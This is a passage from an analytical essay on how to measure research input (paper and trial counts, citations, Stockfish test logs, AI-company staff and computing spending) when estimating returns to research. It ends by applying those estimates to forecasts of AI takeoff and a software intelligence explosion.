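| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

Both versions use the same figures for years of life saved, so the whole difference comes from the filter. Cancer trials grew four times as much as cancer publications, so productivity measured by trials fell four times as far. At these rates, productivity in cancer research halves every 116 years if we count publications and about every 14 years if we count trials.

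The stricter count, which includes only trials, grew much faster than the count of all medical papers, because trials went from a small share of the medical literature to a larger one. Leaving out marginal papers might have been expected to slow its growth. It isn't obvious which count is better. Trials are closer to patients, but new treatments also depend on laboratory research, which the trial count leaves out. Doctors may also have started to test more treatments in formal trials without doing more research overall.

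PubMed's "clinical trial" tag is unreliable. *Counting Clinical Trials* (Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller, 2024) points out that PubMed attached it to 19,937 records from 2005 but only 7,518 from 2006, apparently because its indexers had moved to more specific tags. PubMed also attaches it to reviews and meta-analyses that discuss trials without reporting a new one.

To get a cleaner count, Durvasula and colleagues had GPT-4 label 64,000 abstracts and trained smaller models on the labels. They used these models to sort 1.8 million candidate records from 2010 onwards and found about 152,000 drug trials. The number of trials per year was essentially constant, although counts based on the tag rose sharply. The number of papers that cite trials did increase a lot, and these are the papers a crude filter is most likely to mistake for trials.

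A filter with a constant error rate can still produce a false trend. Suppose a field publishes 11,000 trials and 31,000 related papers a year, and the filter accepts all the trials but also wrongly accepts a tenth of the related papers. The count is then 14,100. If the related papers double while the trials stay the same, the count rises 22%, to 17,200.

The new data begin in 2010, so they overlap with only the last two years of the heart disease series and not at all with the cancer series. They cannot show how much of the earlier growth in trials was real.

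### Weighting papers by citations

Weighting a paper count by citations can favor findings that do not hold up, even though researchers presumably cite work they rely on. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations to 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate, from psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not change after the replication results came out, and only 12% of later citations to the failed findings acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to results they find interesting.

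Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, disputes the result. Raff objects that the original analysis used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean, when the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used standard errors that allow for unequal variance, which weakens this objection. A more serious problem is that the result depends on the sample. The shared data contained 139 papers instead of 80, and Raff could not reconcile the two numbers. In six regressions on the larger sample, some with medical papers added, Raff never found that papers that failed to replicate had more citations. A model with separate effects for each field found no relationship in psychology, economics or social science, and more citations for replicable papers in medicine.

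*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post that shares its title with the original study, objects to classifying papers as replicable or nonreplicable based on the result of a replication study. The same caution applies to machine learning, where careful re-tests of the same optimizers have produced conflicting results.

Researchers also disagree about whether papers lose citations after their findings are challenged. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 psychology papers and estimated that a published replication failure is associated with an average fall of 14% in later citations. A fall of that size would still leave a failed finding with most of its weight in a count based on citations. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, found no effect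 on citations when the *American Economic Review* published critical comments on its own papers.

Raff found that reproducible machine learning papers receive more citations. The data come from Raff's earlier *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), which covers attempts to reimplement the methods in 255 papers. But reproducing a method doesn't test whether it beats a well-tuned baseline. In the invented image classifier example, another team could reimplement the new method, reach 84% and declare the paper reproducible, even though the gain came from tuning.

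The same limitation applies to *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026), which found that papers on AI for healthcare with public data and shared code had on average 110% more citations than papers with neither. Public data and shared code are measures of openness, and a paper that shares its code can still use a weak baseline.

Even if citations identified the better papers, weighting by them would hardly change the growth rate of the input. Every citation a paper receives is a reference in another paper. If a field's papers grow at a steady rate, and researchers keep citing the same number of papers of the same ages, total citations to each year's papers grow exactly as fast as the number of papers. The weighted count then gives the same r as the raw count, whatever happens to the surviving share. If reference lists get longer, the weighted count grows faster than the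 raw count. Dividing by each year's average number of citations per paper removes that effect, but it also makes the weighted count equal the raw count. Citations can therefore help compare papers from 2020 with each other, but not the average paper from 2020 with the average paper from 2012.

### Innovations that large models use

Getting an innovation adopted is harder than getting it cited. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) recorded which innovations the ten largest publicly documented language models used as of June 2023. They took the innovations from a survey of language models, traced each to the earliest paper that introduced it, and looked for evidence of its use in the papers describing the ten models.

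The study set out to compare companies, and its ranking differs a lot from a ranking by papers. Google and Microsoft led in publications. The ten models used Google's innovations, such as the Transformer, about three times as often as OpenAI's. Microsoft is not among the seven companies credited with an innovation.

Such a list could also be used to weight papers. A paper would get one point for each of the ten models that uses its innovation, so most papers would get none and a few eight or ten. Adding up the points by year of publication would give an input series. The weighting would filter out methods that work only in small models, which many re-tests cannot do.

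However, innovations take time to spread. A paper from 2022 had about a year to influence models documented by June 2023, whereas a paper from 2017 had about six years. Recent papers therefore get too few points, which makes the input appear to grow too slowly and r appear too high. One remedy is to count only adoption within a fixed period after publication, much as Cottier and colleagues counted citations in the year of publication and the following three years. This treats publication years equally but gives no credit to ideas that take longer to be adopted.

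Hindsight causes the opposite error, because a list based on the models of 2023 includes old papers only if their ideas are still in use. It omits improvements to LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced, even if they accounted for much of the progress at the time. This undercounts older work, so the input appears to grow too fast and the estimate of r is too low. Making a separate list from the leading models of each period would help, but each list would contain only a handful of innovations, and adding or removing one paper could change the growth rate considerably.

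Adoption also depends on habit and on what companies disclose. Most developers kept using AdamW even though Wen and colleagues found that some other optimizers trained small models faster, so the papers that introduced those optimizers would get few points or none.

### Adjusting for researchers' ability

Another approach is to weight people instead of papers. Ekerdt and Wu estimate, mainly from earnings, that the average ability of US researchers has declined. The expansion of college education alone would have caused a larger decline, but the share of graduates who became researchers fell, which slightly raised average ability.

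They also report test scores from two generations of Americans. Scientists and engineers had lower and more spread-out scores in the later generation, but other workers' scores did not change in this way. Test scores have a big advantage over citations and adoption because they don't depend on whether a person's research succeeded. Earnings are less independent of that success, since successful researchers may be paid more.

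Bloom and colleagues' measure, research spending divided by the wage of graduates, does not solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues note that it may not account for the difference between the marginal researcher and the average one. If the expansion of college lowers the average ability of graduates, it also lowers their average wage, and dividing by that lower wage overstates the number of effective researchers.

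Adjusting for a decline in researchers' ability like the one Ekerdt and Wu estimate would make little difference for machine learning. Their estimated fall of 49% over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, while the number of authors in computer vision doubled every 13 months. The same yearly decline would raise r for computer vision only from 1.45 to 1.48. Ability could have fallen faster in a field that grew so quickly, but it could also have risen if high salaries attracted very able people from physics or mathematics. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, the direction of the change depends on whether the people best suited to research are also the most able overall.

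### When the input becomes a measure of output

The main objection to filtering by success is circularity, because effective input comes close to measuring output. In the following invented series, each surviving paper adds 1% to efficiency, with growth rates in logarithms so that they add up. The two fields have the same number of surviving papers and the same progress, but different total numbers of papers.

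| Year | Surviving papers | Growth in efficiency | All papers, field X | All papers, field Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20% | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 30% | 60 | 120 |
| 3 | 25 | 25% | 50 | 200 |
| 4 | 40 | 40% | 80 | 640 |
| 5 | 35 | 35% | 70 | 1,120 |

Fitting the Jones law of motion to the surviving papers gives λ = 1 and β = 0 in both fields, with no error. The fit is perfect because the second and third columns contain the same information, and it would be perfect for any other numbers in the second column. These estimates therefore don't show that research never gets harder.

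Suppose that every paper in both fields reports real work and costs the same. In field X, it always takes two papers to produce one survivor, so research does not get harder. In field Y, it takes two papers in the first year and 32 in the fifth. If the trend continues, keeping efficiency growing at 35% in the sixth year will take 2,240 papers, of which 35 will survive. The filtered count includes only those 35, so it is useless to a funder planning a budget, who must pay for all 2,240 to get them.

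In field Y, the number of attempts needed per success rose 16-fold between the first and fifth years, while efficiency rose about 3.2-fold from the start of the first year to the start of the fifth. With λ = 1, that implies a β of about 2.4 and an r of about 0.4. Counting only the papers that prove useful hides these diminishing returns completely.

Real surviving papers differ in how much they contribute, so a simple count of them would not track progress this closely. Weighting each paper by the size of its gain would bring the circularity back, because the more accurately the weights measure usefulness, the closer the input comes to being a second measure of output. Adoption lists identify the papers that mattered better than citations do, so this objection applies more strongly to them.

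### Which papers to leave out

The correct answer for field Y depends on what its other papers contain. Suppose all its growth beyond field X consists of machine-written manuscripts about experiments that nobody ran. Removing them leaves 40, 60, 50, 80 and 70 papers, the same as in field X, and it is right to conclude that research has not become harder. If the extra papers instead report real experiments that did not work out, removing them is a mistake. The same number of papers survives in both cases, so a filter based on survival cannot distinguish them.

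A legitimate filter selects papers by whether they involved research, which someone could in principle judge before learning whether the method worked. It can remove fabricated studies, duplicates, surveys that report no new experiments, and papers that a subject tag includes by mistake, such as those that use linear programming to schedule staff. It can also count three papers as one if a team split a single project among them. The clinical trial count follows the same principle, since a trial that finds a drug useless counts as much as one that finds a cure.

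The filter also has to work equally well for papers from every year. Durvasula and colleagues labelled about 3,000 abstracts by hand and set aside 993 of them to test the final classifier, which got 27 wrong. Someone filtering machine learning papers could do the same with a sample from each year, checking for evidence of experiments and ignoring prose style.

A paper count used to estimate how much progress more effort would produce should include honest failures, among them many papers whose gains were illusory. A paper that took much less effort than others should get less weight, whether or not its gain held up.

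Raw paper counts already leave out many failures because researchers often do not publish them. This happens even in medicine, where the law requires many trials to report their results. Durvasula and colleagues cite research that found about 60% of trials on the main US registry lacked required data at their deadline. In machine learning, almost every study that proposed a version of SMOTE declared its own version the best, so papers with illusory gains may make up much of the published record of failed attempts.

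## Measuring effort by tests run, staff, computing and spending

Experiment logs, staff numbers and budgets cover the failed attempts that researchers do not publish, and they don't grow when a team turns one project into three papers. But these records are hard to get. The best series comes from a volunteer chess project, and the estimates for AI companies are based on a few years of partial figures.

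### Tests of a chess engine

Anyone can propose a change to Stockfish, a free and open-source chess program, but the change must pass test games before the project adopts it. Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a guide for contributors, explains the procedure. A contributor submits a single idea to Fishtest, a platform that spreads test games over many computers. The altered program first plays the current one in fast games, with 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. If it passes, it plays again with six times as much time. If it passes both rounds, the contributor can ask the maintainers to adopt the change, though they may still refuse, for instance if it makes the code much more complicated.

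Fishtest plays games until the results are 19 times as probable under one of two hypotheses as under the other, so the number of games isn't fixed in advance. The hypotheses are about how much the change adds to the program's strength in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A lead of 2 points corresponds to an expected score of 50.3%. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the hypotheses are gains of 0 and 2 points in the fast round and of 0.5 and 2.5 in the slow one.

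By the standard formula for such tests, a change with no effect has a 5% chance of passing the fast round and about a 1% chance of passing the slow one. Only about one such change in 1,700 passes both. Because the tests are this strict, a change worth 1 point passes both rounds only about 9% of the time, so Stockfish rejects many small but real gains.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250802-1350* (2025) records a typical successful change. It passed the fast round after 150,240 games, with 39,305 wins and 38,819 losses, and the slow round after another 159,120 games. Both results suggest a gain of a little over 1 point. By comparison, many published gains for reasoning models were measured on a test with 30 problems.

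Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests that Fishtest completes per day as the research input, so a rejected idea counts as much as an adopted one. They measured output by converting Stockfish's rating into algorithmic efficiency, with about 99 Elo points equal to a doubling. This gave them 255 usable measurements of progress between 2013 and 2024, whereas they had one average growth rate for each field where they counted authors.

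Their fitted λ of 0.39 means that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31%. Their estimate of r is 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, so it is not significantly below 1.

The growth-ratio estimate is 2.4, because efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%. It is so much higher because it assumes steady growth, and by the fitted law Stockfish was improving faster than it could sustain. In the long run, tests growing at 23% a year support efficiency growth of only 0.825 × 23%, or 19% a year. At the average rates, the growth rate of efficiency should have been changing by

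λ g_I − β g_A = 0.392 × 0.23 − 0.476 × 0.55 = −0.17,

which is a fall of about 17% a year. The growth ratio ignores this slowdown and treats 55% as permanent.

The low λ adds to the problem, because running ten times as many tests on Fishtest makes progress only about 2.5 times as fast at a given level of efficiency. Much of Stockfish's improvement would have happened even if the number of tests had stayed constant, but the growth ratio is calculated as if all of it came from the growth in testing. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio approaches the correct value when λ is large and the input keeps rising, because the most recent effort then accounts for most of the progress.

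The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of effort. As an engine gets stronger, the remaining improvements tend to be smaller and take more games to detect. Chessprogramming Wiki suggests testing hypotheses 10 points apart for weak engines, compared with 2 points for Stockfish. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of games needed. If Stockfish's tests have become longer, the number of tests understates the growth in computing, and the estimate of r is too high.

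Some tests aim only to show that the program plays no worse after someone removes code. Others try out new versions of the small neural network that Stockfish has used since 2020 to judge positions. Contributors train these networks before uploading them to Fishtest, so the test count leaves out the computing used to train them. It also leaves out the hours people spend thinking of ideas. None of this affects r if it stays in proportion to the number of tests, but the introduction of neural networks probably changed the proportion.

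### Whether an input predicts progress at all

Researchers can use yearly or daily data to test whether an input has any connection with progress. Erdil and colleagues fit the Jones law of motion twice, once with λ fixed at zero, so that effort has no influence, and once with λ free. The version with λ free always fits at least as well, so they use a likelihood ratio test to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

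For Stockfish, p is about 0.004, so the best fit with λ free makes the data roughly 60 times as probable as the best fit without it. For US productivity, p is 0.13 and the ratio is only about three. When Erdil and colleagues resampled the US data 100 times, six of the samples gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress.

They also fitted both versions to the first 80% of the Stockfish data and used them to predict the rest. The version with λ free gave the remaining data about 16 times as high a probability as the other version did. They chose the 80% cut so that the jump caused by neural networks in 2020 fell in the first part. With an earlier cut, the result would have depended mainly on which version predicted the jump better.

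This check doesn't work for the fields with author counts, because a law with λ = 0 and β = 0 reproduces a single average growth rate exactly if θ is set to match it. No input series can improve on that fit, so the data give no grounds for preferring author counts to paper counts, or either of them to an irrelevant series.

An input can pass the check and still be measured incorrectly. If each chess test took 5% more computing every year, busy months would still tend to bring more progress than quiet ones, so the test count could still pass. But its trend would be wrong, and r depends heavily on the trend. The same would be true of a yearly paper count if the share of papers whose gains hold up fell steadily.

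### Staff and computing at OpenAI

No AI company publishes anything like Fishtest's log, so Ho and Whitfill built an input for language models from OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. If 1% more computing raises the research input by ε% and 1% more labour raises it by (1 − ε)%, then under steady growth

r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L),

where g_K and g_L are the growth rates of computing and labour. In logarithms, Ho and Whitfill put g_K at 1.3 a year (a factor of 3.7), g_L at 0.85 (a factor of 2.3) and the growth of efficiency at 1.1 (a factor of 3).

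They took ε from OpenAI's budget. In 2024, the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing, which makes computing 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, but including their shares in the company and a wider range of research costs, raises this to about 75%. The average is 67%, so

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1/1.15 ≈ 0.96.

This is below their entire paper-based interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. OpenAI's input doubled about every seven months. If efficiency grew equally fast in both calculations, the paper-based central estimate of about 1.9 implies that input doubled only about every 14 months.

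A likely explanation for this difference is that the company figures leave out academic research, since OpenAI expanded much faster than AI research as a whole. A rise in illusory gains cannot explain it, because correcting for that rise would push the paper-based r even further above 0.96.

It is unclear how much outside research contributes to a company's progress. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, although they can learn from the leaders. Outside ideas evidently do not save a company most of the work of experimenting, but they may still contribute a lot to its progress.

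The figure for growth in research computing, g_K, is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill took it from OpenAI's annual spending on computing. Epoch AI estimates that the part of this spending that went to research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. That is a factor of 1.8, far below the 3.7 in the calculation, though it covers only one year. The $5 billion is also five times the figure Ho and Whitfill used for research computing. If it is right, and salaries were $700 million, computing should have a weight of 88%.

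The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Growth of input (log, per year) | r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's values | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Computing has a weight of 59% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| Computing has a weight of 88% | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| Research staff grow at 0.6 instead of 0.85 (invented) | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Research computing grows by 80% a year | 0.67 | 1.63 |
| Half of the input is outside research growing by 20% a year (invented) | 0.67 | 1.65 |

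The weights given to staff and computing have little effect because both grew quickly. The last two rows come close to the paper-based estimate, so the difference between papers and company data may be due less to the quality of papers than to whose research each covers and to poor figures for computing.

Staff numbers have a similar problem to subject tags. OpenAI's total includes sales, legal and customer support staff. If their share rose after ChatGPT became a large business, total staff grew faster than research staff, and r is a little too low. Using headcount also assumes that all researchers are equally productive.

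### Whether computing can replace researchers

The weighted average describes small changes from a company's current mix of staff and computing. The weights can shift if staff and computing grow at different rates over several years. The shift depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Staff and computing are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

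*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep its costs down buys more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. The relationship is

log(K/L) = σ log(w/p) + constant,

where w is the wage and p the price of computing. In this version, σ is 2.58. A 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing goes with about 28% more computing per employee, which makes the two strong substitutes.

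Whitfill and Wu's second version replaces computing with the number of experiments a company can run at the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing. This version gives σ = −0.10, a negative value that is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two versions lead to different conclusions about the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies moved more of their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace staff. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

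| Sample or method | σ, computing | σ, full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the different price calculation is an exception. Its estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which suggests complements, but it is too close to 1 to rule out mild substitution. How they price computing can therefore matter as much as whether they count computing or experiments.

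The data on quantities are weaker still. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments is research computing divided by training computing, so this assumption makes it constant. The second version is meant to explain that number but has no data on how it varied. Their wage data are partly estimates from job postings and salary websites, and their headcounts include staff who do no research.

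Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report very different proportions. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing bills when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these bills with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. Epoch AI had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI, which rented nearly all its computing in 2024.

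| Company | Research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent about nine dollars on experiments, artificial training data and other research for every dollar it spent on final runs. Whitfill and Wu assumed only a third of a dollar for every dollar spent on training. Some of this gap may come from definitions, since a report on "training" could include runs that never led to a released model. Denain and Wu also warn that experiments use chips less efficiently, so a dollar buys fewer calculations in experiments than in a final run.

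A ratio that is wrong by the same factor every year is harmless, for the same reason that a constant surviving share is. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could overturn their results, especially those for full-size experiments. Observing three companies for about a year each is not enough to show whether the ratio changed.

The choice between the two versions also affects r. If we measure computing by the number of full-size experiments, and OpenAI could run no more of them in 2025 than in 2022, its research input grew only through staff. The growth rate is then 0.33 × 0.85 = 0.28 instead of 1.15, and r is 3.9 instead of 0.96. Progress and spending are the same in both cases, and the estimates differ only in whether they count calculations or experiments.

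Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly giving research teams different amounts of staff and computing to find out how well one replaces the other. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the two are complements.

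### Weighting each input by its cost

The spending-weighted input that Cunningham and colleagues use combines human researchers (L), computing for experiments (E) and the computing that runs AI systems as researchers (K). It grows at the rate

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K,

where each S is that part's share of research spending.

Spending shares can serve as weights if companies minimise costs. If an extra dollar for staff produced more research than an extra dollar for experiments, such a company would move money to staff until an extra dollar on either was equally useful. An input's share of the budget would then equal its share of the effect, so if experiments take 60% of the money, 1% more experiments raises the research input by 0.6%. Companies can misjudge how useful each input is, and the shares then reflect their beliefs.

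The same formula gives a second way to measure the input. Growth in total spending is the growth in quantities plus the growth in prices, so

g_R = (growth in research spending) − (growth in input prices).

Measuring effort by spending requires a price index, and no standard one suits AI research, where computing gets rapidly cheaper and wages do not. Ho and Whitfill appear not to have corrected for prices when they took the growth of computing from OpenAI's spending. If the price of computing fell by 20% a year (an invented figure), g_K would be 1.52 instead of 1.3, and r would fall from 0.96 to 0.85. Rising pay, by contrast, can make spending overstate the growth of research. If companies competing for the same researchers double salaries, spending rises without any more research, unless the higher pay attracts better people.

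Cunningham and colleagues list the data that exist and what they would like companies to publish.

| Quantity | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | Estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year | Computing used to train models since 2024 |
| Researchers | Total staff at leading companies, growing two- to threefold a year | Researchers and engineers counted separately, by seniority |
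| Computing for experiments | OpenAI's share for 2024; total AI chips growing 3.3-fold a year | Spending over time and by area of research |
| Computing for AI researchers | No spending data | Spending over time and by area of research |
| Total research spending | Computing bills from a few companies | A series over several years and a price index |

Because they have little data, they assume that staff and experimental computing both triple every year. Since both grow at the same rate, their weights don't affect the result, and g_R is log 3, or 1.10, as long as AI researchers are a small part of the budget. They base the growth in experimental computing on the growth of all AI chips, most of which may well be used for other purposes.

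With that input held fixed, r depends entirely on which estimate of efficiency growth goes into the numerator.

| Efficiency growth per year | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | Whole development process | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | Whole development process | 2.10 |

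Cunningham and colleagues use 3-fold growth and get r = 1. There is a case for using one of the higher figures, because company staff and computing budgets cover everything from pretraining to the final stages of development, and the measure of progress should cover the same work. Dividing progress in pretraining by the growth of the whole research budget probably makes r too low. But the two estimates that cover the whole process imply different values of r, 1.14 and 2.10, and better data on spending would not settle which is right.

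Companies could easily supply the weights. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they report computing as a share of all research and development spending. They already track these costs for budgets and taxes, and separating computing from labour is simple accounting. The share is meant to show how far AI has taken over research, since computing should take up more of the budget as AI does more of the work. The share could also rise for other reasons, such as more expensive experiments.

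Outsiders currently have to estimate from partial information how AI companies divide their spending. In a breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. The most visible figures are often of little help. For example, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but the total does not show how much will go to research.

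### Work done by AI systems

Staff numbers made sense as a measure of labour when people did nearly all the research. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a July announcement of a new family of models, reported that the share of the company's research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The company's use of AI agents, measured by the amount of text they process and produce, grew about 22-fold. OpenAI adds that these figures do not measure research progress on their own.

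Cunningham and colleagues take the 100-fold rise in AI coding's share of research computing to mean that research input is now growing much faster, but the figure alone does not establish this. A share cannot exceed 100%, so AI coding must have used less than 1% of research computing at the start. Suppose it rose from 0.05% to 5% while total research computing stayed the same. Experiments then lost about 5% of their computing. In the spending-weighted formula, the gain from AI coding and the loss from experiments cancel out, because the company only moved money between two uses it considers equally valuable at the margin. Total research computing did grow, and that growth, rather than the shift toward AI coding, raises the input. OpenAI did not disclose how large it was.

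The formula also counts the computing used by AI models that do research, but ignores how good the models are. If a new model does twice as much useful work on the same chips, g_K does not change. Cunningham and colleagues add a separate term for the effect of better models on research, but they have almost no evidence for it. In surveys they cite, technical workers say AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff say about four times. Cunningham and colleagues think the higher figure is very likely an overestimate.

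Some companies count lines of code instead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the number of lines each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Counting lines of code has the same weakness as counting papers, because research produces both along the way and AI has made both much easier to produce. An engineer who has a model write a long program to test a bad idea adds thousands of lines, far more than someone who finds a ten-line change that makes training faster. Stockfish has a separate kind of test for changes that simplify the program. Successful simplifications usually make the code shorter, so they would add almost nothing to a count of added lines.

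Using code output to measure labour would also lower r substantially. An eightfold rise in code over about two years is a growth rate of roughly 1.0 a year. If work per engineer really grew that fast, and staff made up a third of the research budget, g_R would rise from 1.10 to 1.45 and r would fall from 1 to 0.76. If work per engineer instead grew by a factor of 1.4, the low end of the survey answers, r would fall only to 0.95.

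A log of experiments would measure AI research better than a count of people or code, because it could record the computing used in each attempt, whether a person or a model proposed it. But the number of experiments could become as misleading as the number of papers. If agents submitted thousands of random changes to Fishtest, the number of tests per day would soar and nearly all of them would fail. The computing would be a real cost and belong in a measure of spending, but the number of tests would be close to useless as a guide to how much serious research was going on.

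## What the choice of input does to takeoff models

Models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems would take over AI research, use r to predict whether progress would keep speeding up. Several estimate r from author or paper counts, so an error in the counts carries over into the forecast. How much the error matters depends on how close r is to 1 and on what the model assumes about computing, training time and the quality of automated research.

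### When progress accelerates

When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, research input rises in proportion to A, and the Jones law of motion becomes

g = (1/A) dA/dt = c A^(λ−β),

where c is a constant. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, which is the condition for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without any new hardware.

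The same equation gives the timing. Since g is proportional to A^(λ−β), it grows at (λ − β) times the growth rate of A, so dg/dt = (λ − β) g². Starting from a growth rate of g₀, the solution is

1/g = 1/g₀ − (λ − β) t.

Progress is ten times as fast as at the start when 1/g has fallen to a tenth of its first value, which takes

T = 0.9 / ((λ − β) g₀).

The table uses λ = 1 and g₀ = 1.1. This g₀ means threefold growth a year, a common estimate for language models. The middle r is the growth ratio for computer vision. The other two values correct it for a surviving share that doubled or halved over the decade.

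| r | β | Rise in A before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 (share doubled) | 0.76 | 17,000-fold | 3.5 years |
| 1.45 (no correction) | 0.69 | 1,700-fold | 2.6 years |
| 1.63 (share halved) | 0.61 | 390-fold | 2.1 years |

Correcting r by about a tenth therefore moves the date by six to ten months. The shift is much larger when r is close to 1, because λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r). At r = 1.2 the wait is 4.9 years, and at r = 1.1 it is 9 years. If r is estimated at 1.05 but the true value is 10% lower, the acceleration never happens.

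The timing also depends on λ, which the growth ratio cannot determine. With λ = 0.5 instead of 1, every time in the table doubles. A paper count can therefore give exactly the right r and still leave the time uncertain by a factor of two or more.

When r = 1.45, the equation makes g infinite after 2.9 years, less than four months after progress reaches ten times its starting pace. The equation must fail before g becomes infinite, so the later part of any such forecast is the least reliable.

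Progress can also be rapid when r is below 1. In an example from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), r is 0.7 and software initially doubles in a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### Forecasts that start from author counts

Forethought, a research organisation, explains the threshold with a toy model that measures progress in "papers". One AI system writes a paper a month. Its first two papers, which take two months, double efficiency and allow a second system to run. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down.

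In the toy model, every paper reports a real gain. If half of them were always worthless, each doubling would take twice as long, but progress would still accelerate in the first case. A fall in the share of papers that hold up can end the acceleration. Suppose all the papers hold up during the first doubling and the share then falls by a quarter with each further doubling. The second doubling then takes four papers instead of three, and the third takes eight instead of four and a half. Two systems write four papers in two months, and four systems write eight in the same time, so efficiency keeps doubling every two months.

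To estimate a realistic r, the same report starts from Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which uses the number of authors to measure research input. It warns that this number may not match the true input, for instance if the average quality of researchers changed, but does not correct for this. It raises the estimate to between 1 and 4 to include new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run, then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would stop growing.

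The report also includes a rough check that does not use publication data. Algorithms of all kinds improved by a median of 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought puts little weight on this estimate. Most programmers do not develop new algorithms, so their number could have grown at a very different rate from research effort.

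Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) makes the adjustments one at a time.

| Step | Reason | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Authors and training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after the main training run | 4 |
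| Reduce by a quarter | Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger hardware to develop new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Researchers use up easier gains before full automation | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The factor of 9/16 comes from changing the measure of progress in image recognition. Training efficiency doubled every 9 months by the original estimate but every 16 months by an OpenAI estimate that held performance fixed. Each of the first three multiplications changes r more than doubling or halving the surviving share would.

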